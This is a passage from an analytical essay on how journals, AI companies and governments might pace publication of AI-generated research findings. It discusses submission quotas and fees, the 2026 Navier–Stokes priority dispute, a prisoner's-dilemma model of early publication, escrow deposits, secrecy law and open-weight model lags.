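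Applicants have found ways round simpler versions of the score. When the European Patent Office introduced fees for extra claims in 2008, applicants wrote fewer claims without giving up breadth of protection. Descriptions have grown longer where length costs little. The US patent office tried a firmer rule in 2007, limiting applicants to 25 claims as of right, but withdrew it in 2009 after a court challenge. Combining several counts makes evasion harder, because an applicant who cuts claims usually has to explain more in each one. But language models are very good at rewriting text to fit such constraints, so the score would probably become less effective each year.

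### When the three-year gain disappears

The three-year median gain mentioned earlier comes from 100,000 simulated cases in which Naito compared the full scheme with hiring and training alone. The full scheme delayed overload longer in 91 per cent of them. The result depends heavily on how much work the score would remove and for how long, and Naito had to assume both because nobody has tried it.

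In the main simulations, the score initially removes between 50 and 95 per cent of the load, and the effect fades over 5 to 50 years. If it removes half and fades within five years, the scheme does better than hiring in only 20 per cent of cases and worse in 31 per cent. Running the scheme takes resources from hiring, so the institution is left worse off if the scheme stops working. If the score removes only 30 per cent at first, the effect has to last about 40 years before the scheme does better than hiring in most cases. If the scheme took nothing from hiring, the median gain would rise to five years.

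On its own, a limit on the number of submissions left overload at year 5 in the median case. One reason is that the simulated limit lets submissions double before it takes effect. At the assumed growth of 10 to 27 per cent a year, doubling takes three to seven years, and by then many of the simulated institutions are already overloaded. Combining the score with a limit that allowed only 25 per cent growth raised the median delay to four years.

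All the simulations also begin with reviewers using at most half of their capacity. The three-year figure therefore hardly applies to institutions that are already overloaded, where demand for limits is strongest. For them, the scheme can only reduce the amount of work that exceeds capacity. In the median case, the share of work exceeding capacity in year 10 is 82 per cent with hiring alone and 50 per cent with the scheme. By year 20 it is above 90 per cent either way.

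### Who bears the cost

arXiv's cap does little harm to good work, because a strong author's third paper waits for weeks at most. An annual limit of three is much stricter, since a fourth good paper must wait until January or go to another journal, whereas a fee lets it through at once. Naito's score penalizes long and thorough work most. If a typical mathematics paper has 25 pages, OpenAI's 199-page paper on the zeta function would be about eight times the usual length. A sixteen-hour wait is trivial for a theorem that important but could seem excessive to a student with a long and careful thesis chapter.

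A student gets the same quota as a famous professor, which is fair to newcomers in one way. But counting rejected papers toward the quota hurts people who are still learning what arXiv accepts, and two early rejections use up a newcomer's quota for the month. arXiv could restore the lost submission after a first rejection without giving prolific authors much room to abuse the exception.

A quota's effect on collaborations depends largely on whose allowance a paper uses. If a journal allows three papers a year per author and counts each paper against every co-author, five people can submit 15 between them by writing alone, but only three if they always write together. A supervisor with ten students would reach the limit long before the students did, and might have to leave their own name off papers they had contributed to. Counting only the submitter avoids this but opens the loophole that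 telescoper describes. Dividing each paper's count among its co-authors is a reasonable compromise, but it rewards teams for adding people who did almost nothing.

Fees are hardest on poorer researchers. In the census, 88 journals offered waivers to authors in low-income countries and 18 had a student rate, but these do not help an unfunded researcher in a rich country. Waiting is also unequal in practice, even though everyone has the same number of hours in a day. A company can pay someone else to wait, while waiting is harder for a person with a disability or a long journey to the office. Naito acknowledges these problems and expects them to remain even with regional offices and remote identity checks.

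A fee is the hardest of these rules to evade, since every paper costs the same whoever submits it. Quotas are easier on people without money but depend on knowing who wrote the paper. Some journals may need both. *California Management Review* found that its submission caps were not enough and added a fee in September 2026. Lawford thinks such combinations may have merit, because a fee discourages casual submissions from everyone and a quota stops a rich author from paying for hundreds. With generous waivers, the fee could stay low, and the quota would be the main reason authors had to choose which papers to submit.

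## Who could enforce a pace

arXiv can refuse an author's third paper of the month, but it can't stop the author from posting the paper somewhere else. To enforce a pace, someone has to control a thing that discoverers can't do without. AI companies control the strongest models, and governments can punish people for publishing. Journals and funders control little except credit, though for many researchers that is a great deal.

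### AI companies and the race to be first

A company that discovers something with an unreleased model decides alone when to share the finding. It could easily wait for people to check it, but it gains a lot from being first, as the Navier–Stokes dispute of September 2026 shows.

Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, were collaborating privately. In mid-August they proved that two systems of equations related to Navier–Stokes can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. They had checked the proofs in Lean by 22 August but held them back because they wanted people to read a properly written paper first.

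On 1 September, OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. It then set a new internal model to work on all the open problems, according to its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). "We were curious if ours could do it too," its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote, Live Science reported. OpenAI had a formal proof by 6 September. It contacted the pair behind the rumoured solutions, offering to publish at the same time and to recognize their priority. The pair posted their results late the next day, and OpenAI made its announcement 12 hours later, according to Quanta Magazine.

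OpenAI later realized that the rumours were about the pair, but the two sides still disagree about where OpenAI's ideas came from. Altman said the approaches appeared to differ, which Buckmaster disputes. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public.

Buckmaster had also put drafts into Codex. OpenAI first said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. A day later, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI said it was "impossible" that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months had influenced the system. Buckmaster says he does not know whether OpenAI used his data, and he is not accusing anyone.

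Whoever is right, the race made the papers worse. Buckmaster apologized for the pair's write-ups and said they didn't have the weeks they needed to make the proofs readable because of outside pressure. According to The Next Web, OpenAI described its result on a press call before publishing the proof.

OpenAI's agents found and formalized their proof in less than four and a half days. So if a company holds back a famous result for two weeks of review, a rival could hear of it, start work and publish first.

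A simple model shows why companies may rush even if they would all prefer to wait. Suppose two companies have proved the same theorem, and being first is worth 10 units. If both wait for checking, or both publish early, each has an even chance of being first, which is worth 5. Publishing early lowers a company's payoff by 2 units, because its paper has more errors and worse explanations.

| | B waits | B publishes early |
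|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
| A publishes early | A gets 8, B gets 0 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

Whatever B does, A gets 3 units more by publishing early. The same is true for B, so both publish early and get 3 units each, although each would get 5 if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It gets worse with more competitors. If five companies all wait, each gets only 2 units, while a company that publishes early when the others wait still gets 8.

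### What would make waiting worthwhile

A dated private deposit would let a company prove it found a result first without publishing it immediately. The discoverer could lodge the finished proof with a trusted archive, or publish only its cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file that does not reveal the proof. Once the proof is published, anyone can check that it matches the hash. Robert Hooke similarly published his law of springs as an anagram in 1676 and explained it two years later. If Buckmaster and Alpöge had posted a hash of their Lean files on 22 August, they would have had a public record from ten days before OpenAI started.

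If all the credit depended on the date of deposit, a company that published early would lose 2 units and gain nothing. But deposits don't make headlines, so suppose m of the 10 units go to whoever announces first and the rest to whoever deposits first. A company that publishes early then gains m/2 units and loses 2, so publishing early is still worthwhile if m is more than 4. Deposits should therefore work better for academics, who mainly want credit from colleagues, than for companies advertising a model. OpenAI said it published the Navier–Stokes proof to show its models' progress, and that it would not claim the million-dollar prize.

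Deposits could also encourage people to withhold results, since their priority would be safe. The archive should therefore open each deposit after a fixed period. A deposit shows when someone had a result, but not whether they found it independently. It also does little for people with an almost complete proof, who are often the most afraid that someone else will finish first.

Companies could instead agree to wait. In the two-company example, a penalty of more than 3 units would stop either from breaking the agreement. Violations would be easy to detect because publications are public, whereas a company can hide how much research its models are doing. Finding someone to impose the penalty would be harder.

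Companies that expect to race again can punish each other for breaking an agreement to wait. A company that breaks it gains 3 units once, then loses 2 in every later race if its rival never waits again. With these numbers, keeping the agreement is worthwhile if each race has at least a 60 per cent chance of leading to another. Anthropic and OpenAI coordinated their December announcement about weak cryptography, but both had an unusually strong reason to hold back the details because they feared helping attackers. Competition authorities might object if rivals agreed on when to release ordinary results.

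Outside advisers such as AGMAI could enforce a wait if they had real power. A company could give them that power by contract, for example by letting them decide when to open its deposits. The Yang–Mills committee had something close to this power while it held OpenAI's proof, but concluded that it had no mandate to set a delay policy. A company would also be reluctant to accept such a contract unless its rivals did.

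### Repositories, journals and funders

OpenAI put its October papers on GitHub, which did not require arXiv's permission. A funder can require researchers to have their results checked before publication, but that requirement does not bind anyone who pays for their own computing. Gusev and Bernal Neira needed only $800 a month for theirs.

These institutions have power over academics, who need publications and grants to keep their jobs, but little over a large AI company. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost of solving Navier–Stokes in the "millions of dollars", which is more than the prize was worth.

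The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, shows how an institution can pace recognition without delaying release. Its rules require a solution to be in print for at least two years and to win general acceptance before the institute considers an award. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that three days after OpenAI's announcement, the institute said the problem had "apparently been settled" but that it would assign credit through a deliberately unhurried process. Mathematicians can study the proof in the meantime. The institute's waiting period would discourage haste more if newspapers waited too, but they compete to publish first.

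### What governments can forbid

The United States has long had a system for keeping inventions secret. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency decides that disclosure would be "detrimental to national security", the office can issue a secrecy order, which withholds the patent and forbids the inventor to reveal the invention. Each order lasts for up to a year, but the government can keep renewing it, so an order can last for decades. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) reported 5,680 orders in force at the end of fiscal 2016, a year in which the government issued 121 and lifted 20.

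Secrecy orders mainly affect people who apply for patents. Nobody can patent a theorem, and a company that posts a discovery online does not go through patent review. Public opposition can also defeat an order. In 1978 the government imposed one on an encryption device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and withdrew it after protests.

The rule for information about nuclear weapons is stricter. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, some of it is secret from the moment someone creates it, even in a private laboratory. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* argues that this rule may well apply to AI. If it does, a nuclear weapon design produced by a model could be classified before anyone has read it.

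The government tested the rule in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a small political magazine. Its writer Howard Morland had used public sources and interviews to work out how a hydrogen bomb functions. In March a federal judge forbade the magazine to publish his article. The ban failed because another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, had reached similar conclusions. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Hansen that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November. No higher court ruled on whether the ban was constitutional.

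American free-speech law makes it very hard to obtain a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance. In the leading case, *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the government tried to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying such an order. Two of the six justices would have required proof that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country.

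A working attack on the encryption that banks use might meet that standard, but a theorem that no referee has read would fall far short. The US government therefore probably could not order researchers to publish only as fast as others can check. arXiv can set a cap because the constitutional limit applies to governments, not private repositories. Governments also have much more freedom to regulate what people do with a finding, such as selling a drug.

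European law deals with oversight more directly. Naito cites Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The overseers must be able to monitor the system and to detect and deal with problems. The article does not limit how many decisions one person may oversee or regulate when findings may be published. Naito objects to its assumption that overseers have enough time.

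One provision of Article 14 does tie action to human capacity. When an AI system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. An agency with enough staff to confirm 60 matches a day can act on at most 60, however many the system produces. A hospital could apply the same rule to AI-generated treatment recommendations without delaying the publication of research.

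### Whether the proposals of 2026 cover findings

The NSA has come closest to proposing a limit on findings, though only in cryptography. In early December, Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reported that the agency was considering sweeping restrictions on cryptography research at AI companies. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) reported that the agency had already directed Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to limit this research. The directive would also stop academics from using AI tools for such work, and the agency's legal authority was unclear.

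The NSA is considering measures that include security clearances and government review before publication, according to Basis Desk's *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Cryptography* (2026), an AI-generated news summary. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compared the effort to "a secret regulatory regime". If companies comply voluntarily, a court may never decide whether the agency could have forced them to.

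Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that stopping researchers from looking for weaknesses could leave consumers, businesses and the government itself more exposed. This objection is strong against limiting the research but weaker against reviewing results before publication, because defenders could still look for flaws and report them. Both restrictions would target dangerous findings, so neither would reduce the backlog of harmless papers.

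The other prominent proposals of 2026 are about models. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, outlines legislation on risk assessments, outside testing and the speed at which AI may improve itself. Amodei recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. During that wait, a company could still use the model to prove theorems and publish them.

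Such a wait could still slow findings indirectly. Suppose a company builds a new model every four months, and each one increases the number of findings by half. Findings would grow about 3.4-fold in a year. If a 75-day wait lengthened every cycle by the full 75 days, they would grow about 2.1-fold. Reviewers would have more time to adapt, but would still fall behind if their numbers grew more slowly than the findings.

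Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days, which in this example would still let findings multiply about 3 times. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the shorter period as a sign of the pressure on companies to keep up in the race. The payoff table suggests the same explanation, since a company that would accept a long wait for everyone may lose too much by waiting alone. Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this delay substantial because leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

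Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leading company can benefit from a rule that keeps everyone in their current positions, which is a good reason to have someone else write the rule, although it does not make the rule wrong.

### How long a few companies could hold back findings

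Even if the leading companies agreed to wait, other people would soon have models capable of similar work. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model without the developer's permission, and the developer can't take the weights back.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models trail the best publicly available closed models. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on a combined index of benchmarks. A closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used the length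 of tasks that models can complete to estimate a lag of about 4.4 months.

If a company withholds a finding that its best public model could make, outsiders could probably make it with an open model three to six months later. A finding from an internal model might stay out of reach for longer, about six months if that model is three months ahead of the public ones and open models are three months behind them. These are rough guesses, because a model can match another's benchmark score and still be worse at research.

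The cost of computing delays others from reproducing some findings. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI's agents produced on all the problems they attempted that week would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion of those tokens, or $6.5 million, which few people could spend on a theorem. But the average result in the October release took so little computing that cost would hardly delay anyone trying to reproduce it.

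A three-month lead leaves ample time for a two-week review hold, but not for holding all findings until referees catch up. A longer delay would need the cooperation of every developer that publishes capable weights, including those in China, where American publication rules do not apply.

### What a company can do with a finding it withholds

A waiting period can also be unfair, because the company that holds a finding can go on using it. According to OpenAI's account of its Navier–Stokes work, about 100 of its agents first solved an easier problem, on the Euler equations, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then gave that unpublished solution to agents working on Navier–Stokes and moved more agents to the problem. It published both results within days, so the head start was short. If it had held the Euler proof for 60 days, it could have made 16 consecutive efforts as long as its 88-hour one on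 Navier–Stokes while everyone else worked without the proof.

With other kinds of findings, the advantage could be worth a lot of money. A company could use a faster algorithm in its own products or file patents on a new material before competitors knew it existed. Access to the model matters as well as access to the finding. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) lists open access to research tools among the questions the case raised.

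Escrow would solve part of this problem. The company would deposit each significant finding with an independent body as soon as it was complete. That body would release the finding on a fixed date, so the company could not extend its advantage by inventing reasons for delay. But the company could still use its own copy, and an archive of unpublished attacks on encryption would be an obvious target for thieves. For findings that dangerous, the company should deposit only a cryptographic fingerprint.

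Someone would have to inspect the company's work to enforce a promise not to use withheld findings. Amodei's plan includes embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to employees'. Anthropic has begun working with some. They assess the safety of models, but they could also check which agents had access to an unpublished result.

Auditors could not read everything. OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving Navier–Stokes, and reading them at ten seconds each would take 7,500 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work. Auditors could more easily check access records, provided the company stored each withheld finding separately and logged every person and agent that opened it. They would still find it hard to tell whether someone who had read a proof was using an idea from it in other work.
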